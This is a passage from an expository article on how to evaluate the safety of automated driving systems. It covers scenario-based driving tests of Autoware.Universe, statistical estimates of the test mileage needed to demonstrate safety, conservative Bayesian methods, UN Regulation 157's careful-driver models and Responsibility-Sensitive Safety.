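The researchers ran the full test in simulation on Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system that many researchers use. It passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. (The paper's introduction gives the number as eight, but its abstract and detailed results both say six, and eight is the number of scenarios that the system failed.)

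| Scenario | Cases | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 40 | 40 |
| Turning left at an intersection | 53 | 53 |
| Pedestrian on a crosswalk | 50 | 50 |
| Entering a roundabout | 40 | 40 |
| Stopped vehicle partly blocking the road | 84 | 84 |
| Traffic light | 40 | 40 |
| Vehicle travelling the same way drifts out of its lane | 46 | 39 |
| Turning right as another vehicle goes straight | 37 | 26 |
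| Another vehicle cuts in | 46 | 32 |
| Going straight as another vehicle turns left | 57 | 36 |
| Going straight as another vehicle turns right | 72 | 33 |
| Another vehicle enters the roundabout | 74 | 19 |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 7 |
| Oncoming vehicle drifts into the lane | 51 | 0 |

Autoware.Universe passed 499 of 723 cases (69%) across all the scenarios. The number of cases passed in each scenario is more informative than the verdict. The system failed both the cut-in and oncoming-vehicle scenarios, but it passed 32 of the 46 cut-in cases and none of the 51 oncoming-vehicle cases.

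In the cut-in scenario, the remaining 14 cases each produced at least one collision in three runs. Every case required only braking that human drivers had managed in similar situations. The researchers do not describe a cut-in collision in detail, but they do describe one from the scenario in which another vehicle turns left across the system's path. To avoid that crash, the system had to decelerate at more than 4.3 m/s². It began to brake promptly, within a second, but never decelerated at more than 3 m/s².

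The jaywalking results are worse. The system hit the pedestrian at least once in 26 of the 33 cases. One of these was a low-risk case in which the pedestrian started 14.7 metres away. The system did not brake until it was very close, and then did so even more gently than in the left-turn crash.

Yet the same system passed all 50 cases with a pedestrian on a crosswalk. The researchers' explanation is that the system fails to recognise that a pedestrian intends to cross when there is no crosswalk. The two sets of cases may differ in difficulty, so this is not a controlled comparison. But an examiner who had watched only the crosswalk cases would have badly misjudged how the system treats pedestrians. A human candidate who treats pedestrians safely on crosswalks can usually be expected to do so elsewhere.

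The researchers bypassed the perception software and gave the system the exact position of every other road user, so perception errors can't explain these failures. That makes the result stronger evidence against the planning software. It also means that the test had no equivalent of an eye test, so a system with good planning and bad cameras would have passed.

The scenarios were also artificial because the other vehicles followed a fixed course at constant speed and did not react, whereas a real driver drifting into oncoming traffic might notice and swerve back. Only the traffic-light scenario tested whether the vehicle obeyed the law. The other results depended on collisions, so a vehicle could have passed by driving so timidly that it obstructed everyone behind it. The researchers also note that Autoware.Universe may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's, so its score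 can't be used to judge the self-driving taxis already in service.

The researchers tested one commercial product, a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, on the track at Mcity. A low robotic platform carried a dummy car across its path in one scenario and a dummy child in the other. The Tesla used its own cameras and passed all five cases in each scenario at about 20 miles per hour. The researchers describe this as a check that their method works with real vehicles, not as a verdict on the car. They tried only two of the 14 scenarios, with far fewer cases than in the simulation.

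The ten passes were also for a product that requires a human driver. The Dutch authority, RDW, approved a later version, Full Self-Driving Supervised, in 2026 after more than a year and a half of tests on its track and on public roads, but only as driver assistance. RDW stated that a vehicle equipped with it "is not self-driving".

### How much a pass is worth

One advantage of a test like this is that an outsider can run it. The Michigan researchers needed no information about how each system worked. The results are also easy to understand. A city council can see what it means that a vehicle hit a pedestrian in 26 of 33 cases. Even this minimum standard rules out some systems, since software written to drive at Level 4 failed in situations that the researchers expect human drivers to handle reliably.

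Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving vehicles, objects to what people infer when a car passes a driving test, though he doesn't dispute that a car which fails has a problem. In *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric* (2020), he goes through the human test part by part and finds that each part tests less in a machine than in a person.

A written test for self-driving cars would have to cover the rules, what to do when they conflict, and when breaking one is justified. For example, if a broken-down truck blocks a two-lane road, most drivers wait for a gap and cross the double yellow line to go round it. The eye test checks whether a person needs glasses, but a car's software must also identify what its sensors detect and predict what may happen next. The road test covers parking and signalling but rarely a burst tyre, failed brakes or another driver running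 a red light.

Koopman's main point is about proof of age, a requirement that few people think of as a test. A birth certificate shows that a candidate is a human being of at least 16. A 12-year-old who drove perfectly would still not get a licence. Society uses age as a rough guide to whether someone can reason about consequences, cope with unfamiliar events and slow down when unsure what is going on. Koopman says machine learning is notoriously bad at the last of these. He knows of no way to check that a car has the judgement of even a 16-year-old.

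EE Times' *When Your Teenage Robot Can Drive* (2019) gives an example of such judgement in a situation that no licensing exam includes. A driver notices a mattress working loose on the roof of the car ahead and drops back or changes lanes before it falls.

A supporter of testing could answer that examiners should test for whatever they can't assume. Sivak and Schoettle take this position on recognising fallen power lines and flooded roads, and the jaywalking scenario shows that it can work. Koopman would reply that the list of things to test has no end. Examiners can add the mattress, but human judgement is valuable because it also covers what nobody thought to list. He concludes that no set of tests can prove software safe and that somebody must also examine how engineers designed it. Aircraft makers, for example, use test flights to confirm that careful engineering has worked, not as the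 only evidence that a plane is safe.

Liu and his colleagues accept much of this. They pair the licensing test with the simulated-traffic test because they expect predetermined scenarios to miss unknown dangers. In effect they claim that passing is necessary, which is compatible with Koopman's view that it is not sufficient. The practical disagreement is over how officials and the public would treat a pass. Liu expects it to increase confidence in the vehicles. American licensing officials have warned that a state certificate could create a false sense of security, and the jaywalking result suggests how that might happen if a test included only the crosswalk.

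Even within a scenario, a system with a serious failure rate can pass every run. The 50 crosswalk cases, run three times each, make 150 encounters. A system that hit the pedestrian in 1% of such encounters would still have about a 22% chance of completing all 150 without hitting one.

A driving test is better evidence about software than about people in one respect, because software should not drive any better when an examiner is watching. But developers can prepare their software for a particular test. Google chose its own route in Las Vegas, and any company could tune its software to a published list of 14 scenarios. Examiners could make such preparation harder by varying the distances, speeds and locations without notice.

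A single test result for an automated driving system may apply to thousands of vehicles that run the same software. That justifies a much longer test than a human driver's, and the Michigan test required more than 2,000 simulated runs. An examiner who missed a fault would let it onto the road in all of those vehicles. The authority would also have to decide which software updates require a new test.

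## How many miles would prove safety statistically

A twenty-minute road test is far too short to estimate a crash rate, but an examiner could in principle let the vehicle drive for longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated how much longer in a RAND report. Their main estimates for deaths are 275 million miles without a death to show that self-driving vehicles match the human benchmark, 8.8 billion miles to measure their death rate with reasonable precision, and 11 billion miles to show that they are safer than human drivers.

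### Driving without a failure

The simplest case is a fleet that drives n miles without a failure, which can mean a death, an injury or a crash. Let F be the probability of a failure in any one mile. The probability of driving a mile without a failure is then 1 − F, which is called the reliability, R. If every mile carries the same risk and no mile affects another, the probability of driving n miles without a failure is Rⁿ.

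A dangerous fleet might also get through n miles by luck. The confidence level, C, limits that risk. It is one minus the probability that a fleet exactly as dangerous as the benchmark would have no failures:

C = 1 − Rⁿ

Solving for n gives the distance:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The American traffic death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so F is 0.0000000109 and R is 0.9999999891. For 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is about −3.0 and ln(R) is about −0.0000000109. Dividing the first by the second gives about 275 million miles.

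This result follows because human drivers would cause three deaths on average over 275 million miles, and when the average is three, the chance of seeing none is 5%. By the same reasoning, to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than a benchmark on any kind of failure, a fleet must drive about three times the benchmark's average distance between those failures without having one.

The number of miles depends on the confidence level required. The same formula gives about 420 million miles for 99% confidence and about 64 million for 50%, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components.

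Kalra and Paddock estimated that a fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, pointed out that 10,000 vehicles could do it in six weeks. But a fleet of that size on public roads is already a large deployment, so the public would be exposed to the risk before anyone had measured it.

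The same arithmetic can be applied to a driving test, though Kalra and Paddock did not do so. The average American road test lasts 22 minutes and, at about 22.5 miles per hour, covers some 8.3 miles. Three divided by 8.3 is 0.36, so a test without a crash rules out only crash rates above 0.36 per mile. (Their formula gives 0.30, because it allows at most one failure in each mile.) Human drivers have about 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, so on either figure the test can't rule out a crash rate 150,000 times the human one.

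Google's early self-driving cars drove 1.3 million autonomous miles without a death. By the rule of thumb, that excludes only death rates above about 230 per 100 million miles, roughly 210 times the human rate. Google also had people in the cars to prevent crashes.

By the same arithmetic, even a fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock therefore treat 275 million miles as a lower bound on the distance needed.

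### Measuring a rate and showing an improvement

Their other two calculations allow for failures. If a fleet has x failures over n miles, the estimated failure rate is x/n. For independent rare events, the standard deviation of the failure count is about √x. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so the error as a fraction of the estimate is 1.96√x/x, or 1.96/√x.

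To find how many failures a given precision requires, set that fraction equal to the acceptable error, δ, and solve for x:

x = (1.96 / δ)²

For an error of 20% (δ = 0.2), x is about 96 deaths. A fleet with the human death rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to produce that many, which would take the imaginary fleet of 100 vehicles about 400 years. Halving the error to 10% would require four times as many deaths, and therefore four times as many miles.

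Showing that an automated driving system (ADS) is safer than human drivers requires comparing the human death rate, λ₀, with the ADS death rate, λ₁. Officials might conclude that the ADS is safer when it isn't, or they might fail to detect a real improvement. The confidence level limits the chance of the first mistake. Power is the probability of detecting an improvement if it exists.

Over n miles, the expected difference between the human and ADS death counts is n(λ₀ − λ₁). The random variation in the ADS count is about √(nλ₁). The difference grows faster than the variation as n increases, so with enough miles it stands out. Kalra and Paddock require it to equal 1.645 standard deviations for 95% confidence, plus another 0.842 for 80% power. Solving for n gives:

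n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

Suppose the ADS is 20% safer, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles instead of 1.09. The formula gives about 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the fleet of 100. Over that distance human drivers would cause about 124 deaths on average and the ADS about 99. Leaving out the 0.842 reduces the distance to 5 billion miles, but it also reduces the power to 50%, so a company whose system really was 20% safer would have an even chance of failing to show it.

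The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results for all three kinds of harm in millions of miles, followed in brackets by the time the fleet of 100 would need.

| What the fleet must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate no higher than the benchmark, with no failures | 275 (12.5 years) | 3.9 (2 months) | 1.6 (1 month) |
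| Failure rate to within 20%, if it equals the benchmark | 8,800 (400 years) | 125 (5.7 years) | 51 (2.3 years) |
| Failure rate 20% below the benchmark, with 80% power | 11,000 (500 years) | 161 (7.3 years) | 65 (3 years) |

The last column suggests an easier route. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Bishop (2016) argued that crashes might be the measure that matters. Seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from killing anyone, and driverless cars will still have them. Reading from RAND's graph, he estimated that driving 100 cars 10,000 miles each in a year could show with 95% confidence that they match the human crash rate.

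This argument is reasonable for the people inside the car, but seat belts don't protect pedestrians. His figure of 1 million miles also assumes no crashes. Google's cars had 11 in 1.3 million miles, although seven were too minor to report to the Department of Motor Vehicles. With crashes in the record, the requirement rises to the tens of millions of miles in the lower rows of the table. A commercial fleet could drive that far, but not in a short trial.

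### Larger improvements

A 20% improvement is a modest goal for a technology that can't get drunk or fall asleep. Larger improvements take far fewer miles to demonstrate because they are easier to detect. For a 5% improvement in the death rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives 215 billion miles, which they call "almost ludicrous". It gives 11 billion miles for 20%, and by the same arithmetic about 1.1 billion for 50% and 177 million for 80%.

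The last of these figures, 177 million miles for a system 80% safer than human drivers, cannot be right, because even a fleet that kills nobody would need at least 275 million. The formula fails here because it approximates the number of deaths with a normal distribution (a bell curve), which Kalra and Paddock say suits cases with more than 30 failures. A system 80% safer would cause only about 0.4 deaths on average over 177 million miles. At the mileages the formula gives, the expected number of deaths falls below 30 once the improvement exceeds roughly 31%.

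For rarer deaths, a more exact method uses the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count of rare independent events. Officials would decide in advance how many deaths to allow, and set the distance so that a fleet with the human death rate had only a 5% chance of staying within the limit. The table shows the results of this calculation, which is not in the RAND report, for an ADS 80% safer than human drivers.

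| Deaths allowed | Miles required | Chance that the ADS passes (power) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 55% |
| 1 | 435 million | 75% |
| 2 | 578 million | 87% |

Reaching 80% power therefore takes about 580 million miles, more than three times what the normal formula gives. The fleet of 100 would need 26 years to drive that far. This supports Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that such a fleet could not practically demonstrate any reduction in deaths between 5% and 90%. A fleet of 10,000 would need about 14 weeks.

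Another way to reduce the distance is to test a weaker claim. Kalra and Paddock mention a non-inferiority test, which would show only that the ADS was not worse than human drivers by more than some small amount. This would need fewer miles if the ADS was better than human drivers. However, officials would have to say publicly how much extra danger they were prepared to accept.

Estimates for other roads are similar. In *The Release of Autonomous Vehicles*, Wachenfeld and Winner (2016) estimated that a system for German motorways would need about 6.6 billion kilometres (4.1 billion miles) of test driving. Fatal crashes are rarer per mile there than on American roads as a whole, so comparing a system with human drivers takes more driving.

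### The assumptions behind the numbers

All of these calculations assume that every mile carries the same chance of failure, independent of the other miles. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use the same model in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They consider it an acceptable approximation in many practical cases but acknowledge that it may not hold.

One assumption is that the failure rate stays constant, but a fleet's risk per mile changes with the weather, the season and the time of day. The average is still meaningful if the mix of conditions stays the same. But millions of miles driven mostly in summer may provide little evidence of how safe the fleet is in winter.

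The formulas also assume that failures are independent. Vehicles in a fleet share software, so a fault that causes one crash may cause several on the same day, for example when the first snow falls on a city. Such clustering makes the number of failures less predictable. It also makes a long run without failures weaker evidence of safety, because the fleet may not have met the condition that triggers the fault.

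The test miles must also represent the miles the vehicle will drive in service. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, noted that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in another. Miles an ADS drives on wide suburban roads in Arizona therefore can't simply stand in for miles in a crowded city centre, even if both lie within its operational design domain (ODD).

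Finally, the formulas treat the human death rate as known, but Kalra and Paddock explain that one year's deaths only provide an estimate of it. The rate also changes over time, falling from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles became safer. Kalra and Paddock say a proper comparison would treat the human rate as uncertain too, which would require still more miles.

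The choice of benchmark can matter more than the statistical uncertainty. Leaving out motorcycles lowers the human death rate and so raises the required distance, but location has a larger effect. With NHTSA's estimated death rates for 2025, the zero-failure formula gives about 640 million miles in Rhode Island and 190 million in New Mexico.

### Which miles count after an update

Developers rarely go hundreds of millions of miles without changing their software. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death and receives twenty updates along the way. All of those miles are evidence about the current version if none of the updates made the driving more dangerous. But if the latest update introduced a serious fault, only the miles driven since then are evidence of how safe the current version is. The absence of deaths can't show whether there is such a fault until the new version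 has driven a very long way.

Kalra and Paddock warned in the journal version of their report that a test lasting several years might require even more miles, because they expected developers to improve their vehicles during it.

A strict assessor would count only the miles since the last software update. The imaginary fleet of 100 vehicles drives about 22 million miles a year, so with monthly updates each version would cover about 1.8 million. If a version caused no deaths over that distance, the company could claim only that its death rate was below about 160 per 100 million miles, or 150 times the human rate. Under this policy, a company that updated its software often could never prove much about its death rate.

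In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye estimated the death rate with human drivers at about one per million hours of driving and argued that society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating a rate of one death per billion hours would take about a billion hours of driving, or some 30 billion miles. They added that any change to the planning software would require collecting the same amount of data again, and proposed formal rules for safe distances instead.

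The estimate of 30 billion miles is too low in one respect. At the target rate, one death occurs on average every billion hours, or 30 billion miles. By the zero-failure formula, driving that far without a death gives only 63% confidence that the system meets the target. Reaching 95% would take about 90 billion miles. But the target is a choice, and a system only ten times safer than human drivers would still prevent most road deaths.

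Researchers on aircraft and industrial software faced the same problem decades before driverless cars carried paying passengers. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this limit fails on average once in 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies running continuously, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

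Road vehicles have an easier safety target than airliners. At 25 miles per hour, the death rate for human driving is about 0.27 per million hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a limit for airliners of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, which is about 270 times as strict. There are also far more cars than airliners. A large road fleet can therefore eventually drive enough hours for its death rate to be measured, but it has to carry the public during those hours.

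Butler and Finelli also examined whether reliability growth models could shorten testing. Engineers test a program, fix each fault as it appears, and record how the failure rate falls. The model extends this trend to predict the rate after the latest fix. In one experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target. At ten inputs per second, the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear.

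The reason is that testing finds the frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini show the effect in failure data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the average time to the next failure grew 3.7-fold, while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

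A trend is also weak evidence about the newest version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it may make the program. In their view, the only way to become confident in a fix is to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars by fitting eight growth models to 51 months of Waymo's reports on disengagements, events in which control passes from the ADS to the human driver. The best models predicted a median of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. Zhao and colleagues consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but not for judging safety. If the latest update made the car much more dangerous, the forecast would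 not change until the next failure.

Some of the miles driven before a software update arguably still count. A vehicle may have a simple safety subsystem, separate from the machine-learning software, that stops it when something goes wrong. If the subsystem prevents most serious crashes and the developer hasn't changed it, the overall death rate may stay roughly constant through many updates. Zhao and colleagues use this argument to justify a constant rate as a first approximation, but they note that new driving software may lead the vehicle into different kinds of dangerous situations, including some that the subsystem can't handle.

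### Combining road miles with other evidence

The RAND formulas use only the driving record, but an assessor usually has other evidence, such as simulation results or checks of the safety subsystem. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the driving record. The assessor states how probable different failure rates seem before the road test (the prior), then revises those probabilities using the test results.

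In RAND's method, 95% confidence means that a fleet no better than the benchmark would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. In the Bayesian method, it instead means a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the benchmark, given the record and the prior.

When the data include few or no deaths, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and few people can honestly state a probability for every possible death rate. An assessor who chooses a prior for mathematical convenience may add optimism without noticing.

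Zhao and colleagues avoid this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as "I am 90% confident that this system is at least a hundred times safer than human drivers". Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

For a record without deaths, the worst prior gives a 90% chance that the death rate is exactly a hundredth of the human rate and a 10% chance that it is very slightly above the human rate. The odds that the system is at least as safe as human drivers are therefore 9 to 1 before it drives a mile. To be 95% confident of this, the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1, so the driving record must raise the odds by a factor of about 2.1.

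After 69 million miles, the safe system would have had a 99% chance of causing no deaths and the unsafe one a 47% chance. Dividing 99 by 47 gives 2.1, which is just enough. So a prior confidence of 90% reduces the required mileage from RAND's 275 million to 69 million.

The saving depends on the prior. Zhao and colleagues find that if prior confidence were only 10%, the system would need 476 million miles, many more than RAND's formula requires. A prior confidence of 50% gives 273 million, almost exactly RAND's figure, and an assessor who began at 95% would need no road miles. The dispute about mileage is then about whether anyone can justify 90% confidence before the road test.

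Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on how many similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of dangerous faults after long use. Some conventional safety systems have such a history. It is harder to see where one would come from for self-driving cars, because they are new and there are few kinds of them. In their 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues called the problem of supporting strong enough prior beliefs unsolved.

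Deaths also greatly increase the mileage the method requires. From the paper's theorem, one can calculate that a single death would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. This is because the conservative calculation uses the least favourable reading of the assessor's belief. After a death, that reading is that the "safe" system would have been almost perfect, so even one death is very strong evidence that this is not the safe system. To support a claim of 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles after 43 deaths, the method requires 79 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion for a Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely at the start.

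The distances become manageable when the requirements are less extreme. Zhao and colleagues give the example of vehicles in restricted industrial or agricultural areas, where one failure per thousand miles might be tolerable. With a 90% prior confidence that the system is ten times better than that, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough, while RAND's method needs two to three times as many.

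Zhao and colleagues also extend the method to updates. Suppose the assessor starts from the same 90% prior and the old version drives 69 million miles without a death. She then states how confident she is that the new version is no worse than the old one.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further death-free miles the new version needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
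| 80% | About 170 million |

Even a 1% doubt about the update adds many miles to the requirement. The last row surprisingly requires more than the 69 million miles that a new vehicle with no history would need. This is because the assessor had a strong belief about the old version's safety but has only a weaker, indirect belief about the new one. Including direct evidence about the new version, such as a fresh check of its safety subsystem, would lower the requirement.

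The same calculation applies when a company takes an unchanged vehicle to a new city. To get credit there for miles driven in Phoenix, the company would need evidence that the new city's roads are no more dangerous for its system than Phoenix's, and an assessor who was only 80% confident of that could give it little credit.

These methods need detailed records as well as long ones. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a vehicle's planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by not intervening when there is. The paper shows that if a log counts failures without recording which kind occurred, an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

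Salako and Muhammad also cite "confidence bootstrapping", other researchers' approach to using evidence from the road while limiting harm. A company begins with a small deployment, and its safe operation supports a cautious prediction about a limited period ahead. If that period also passes safely, the prediction becomes stronger and the company can deploy more vehicles. Kalra and Paddock similarly recommend pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives. (Kalra disclosed that her spouse was a principal engineer on Google's driverless-car project, and stated that neither he nor Google had influenced the report.) Staged deployment limits how many people are exposed to the risk while the fleet drives the miles needed to prove a low death rate, but it does not reduce the number of miles.

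## Scenario tests and how they set a pass mark

Scenario-based testing means choosing traffic situations, staging them and judging how the automated driving system (ADS) responds. A driver may go weeks without meeting a dangerous cut-in, whereas a test team can stage one every few minutes on a track and far more often in simulation. But someone has to decide which situations to include and what counts as a good enough response.

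### From a description to a test case

Engineers describe a scenario at three levels of detail, which *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) calls functional, logical and concrete. A functional scenario describes the situation in words. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, such as speeds and distances, each with a range of values. A concrete scenario has a single value from each range. The table shows a cut-in at each level, with illustrative numbers.

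| Level | The cut-in |
|---|---|
| Functional | On a motorway, a slower car moves out of the next lane into the space just ahead of the automated car |
| Logical | Automated car at 20 to 60 km/h; other car 5 to 40 km/h slower; gap of 2 to 60 metres; sideways speed of 0.3 to 1.8 m/s |
| Concrete | Automated car at 60 km/h; other car at 40 km/h; gap of 11 metres; sideways speed of 1 m/s |

A vehicle can only drive the concrete version, and *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) explains that a test case also needs pass and fail criteria. The obvious criterion for a cut-in is that the cars do not touch, but a fair test also needs a rule for separating the collisions that a system should avoid from those that it can't. The logical scenario above includes gaps of 2 metres, and no driver could avoid some of the collisions at that distance.

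Scenario testing also needs a way to choose cases. Speeds and distances vary continuously, so one logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones. Even ten values for each of the four parameters above would give 10,000 cases. Adding the curve of the road, its wetness, the height of the sun and the type of vehicle, with ten values each, would give 100 million.

### Where scenarios come from

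*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) traces the three levels to PEGASUS, a German research project on testing automated vehicles. Early work of this kind in Germany and Japan focused on Level 3 systems for highways, where traffic flows one way and pedestrians are rare. Two successors to PEGASUS, VVM and SET Level, have developed methods for defining critical scenarios and simulating them.

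The International Organization for Standardization turned the approach into a standard, ISO 34502 (*Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, 2022). It guides developers on scenario-based safety evaluation, but only for limited-access highways. Kusano and colleagues describe two kinds of safety target in the standard. A developer can limit how often the system behaves dangerously, for example to less than once in a given number of hours, or require the system to prevent any crash that a model of a competent and careful driver would prevent. Most scenario tests use the second kind because it doesn't require knowing how often each situation occurs.

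Developers' main sources of scenarios include crash records and recorded traffic. Crash records show which situations hurt people, but they usually contain little about the seconds before impact. Recorded traffic supplies that detail. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) extracted 414,770 cut-ins from driving data and described each by the gap and the difference in speed at the moment of the cut-in. That many examples show how common each combination is. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) explains how engineers can assign an event from a recorded drive to an existing logical scenario, or write a new one if none fits.

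The third source is expert analysis. Waymo's engineers systematically combine types of road user, manoeuvres and road features, then discard combinations that could not lead to a conflict. This can produce situations that are not yet in any database, but only from elements that someone thought to include.

### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

The best-known pass mark is in a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping systems, which keep a car in its lane and control its speed while the driver does something else. The regulation dates from June 2020 and entered into force in January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls it the first global regulation for the type approval of an ADS.

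These Level 3 systems have a narrow operational design domain (ODD). They may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original text limited them to 60 km/h. The amended version, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows up to 130 km/h if the system can change lanes by itself in an emergency stop.

The regulation states that an active system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex offers guidance on what is preventable in three situations:

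- *Cut-in*: another vehicle suddenly moves into the lane ahead.
- *Cut-out*: the vehicle ahead suddenly leaves the lane, which may reveal a stationary vehicle in front of it.
- *Deceleration*: the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes.

For each of these, the annex describes a reference driver model, a formula for what a competent and careful driver would do. If the modelled driver would avoid a collision, the collision counts as preventable and the system must avoid it too. In the first of the two models, the driver can only brake, with the following values.

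| Step | Value in a cut-in |
|---|---|
| The cut-in becomes noticeable | When the other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane |
| The driver recognises the risk | 0.4 seconds later |
| The driver starts to brake | After a further 0.75 seconds |
| Braking reaches full strength | After a further 0.6 seconds, at 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²) |

The driver regards a cut-in as dangerous only if the cars would collide within two seconds at their current speeds.

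### Which cut-ins count as preventable

In the concrete cut-in above, the automated car travels at 60 km/h and the other at 40 km/h, so the gap closes at 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second. At that speed, the gap shrinks by 11.1 metres in two seconds, so a gap of 11 metres just counts as dangerous. If the other car holds its speed, the regulation's values give the following sequence.

| Moment | Time | Gap |
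|---|---|---|
| Cut-in becomes noticeable | 0 s | 11.0 m |
| Driver recognises the risk | 0.40 s | 8.8 m |
| Braking starts | 1.15 s | 4.6 m |
| Braking reaches full strength | 1.75 s | 1.7 m |
| Both cars at the same speed | 2.18 s | 1.0 m |

The model driver avoids the crash by a metre, so the crash counts as preventable, and an ADS that hit the other car would fail. If the gap had started at 8 metres, 1.6 metres would have remained when the driver began to brake, and the cars would have collided with a speed difference of about 18 km/h. The standard counts that collision as unpreventable. The boundary between preventable and unpreventable is a starting gap of about 10 metres.

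The driver covers more than half of those 10 metres before touching the brake. A computer that braked just as hard but started after half a second would need only 6.4 metres, so it would also avoid the 8-metre collision. The annex notes that an ADS may be able to prevent some collisions that the model driver could not, but the guidance does not require it to.

The main text contains a separate, binding rule for cut-ins. It starts the measurement later, when the other car's front tyre has crossed 30 centimetres into the lane. From there the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than

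v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed. Multiplying both terms by v turns this time into a distance, which is how far the gap closes if the automated car waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². For the cut-in above, it comes to 0.81 seconds, or 4.5 metres.

The rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, during which the gap closes by 4 metres. Suppose those 0.72 seconds begin when the model driver would first notice the cut-in. If the gap is 4.5 metres at the end, it was 8.5 metres at the start, while the model driver needed 10 metres to avoid a crash. So the binding rule can be somewhat stricter than the guidance. A collision after a starting gap of 9 metres would break the rule, even though the model driver would also have crashed.

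The driver in the second model anticipates more and brakes less hard than the driver in the first. This driver reacts in 0.75 seconds, treats 4 m/s² as comfortable braking and never exceeds 6 m/s². In the same cut-in, the driver would begin to brake gently at any gap below about 42 metres and reach the comfortable limit at about 29 metres. Harder braking begins only below about 8 metres, for a car that has not yet slowed down. The regulation lets authorities take guidance from either model, although the two differ in some cases on which collisions are preventable.

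The regulation's description of a cut-in matters as well as the driver's response. The binding rule covers only vehicles that keep a constant speed, but a real driver may brake after squeezing into a gap. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) criticises the regulation for adopting specific parameters for its three scenarios "without further consideration". It tests the driver models on events from real traffic and on the same events reduced to a few parameters, to see what the simplification changes. The track tests go beyond the formula, since they must include vehicles that accelerate or brake as they cut in.

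The charts for cut-outs and braking also assume that the automated car is two seconds behind the vehicle ahead. At that distance, the first model driver avoids hitting any stationary vehicle that a cut-out reveals, and any lead vehicle that suddenly brakes at up to 1 g. But the regulation allows a car travelling at 60 km/h to follow at 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres. The binding text still requires the automated car to avoid hitting a lead vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, so at that distance it has less room than the model driver had.

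### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Another way to set a pass mark is to write rules for driving and prove that a car that obeys them will not cause a crash. The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the Mobileye engineers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its basic rule is that a car must stay far enough behind the one in front to avoid hitting it, whatever the front car does.

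The minimum distance assumes the worst. The front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car spends its whole response time accelerating, and only then begins to brake, with no more than a guaranteed minimum force. The distance is

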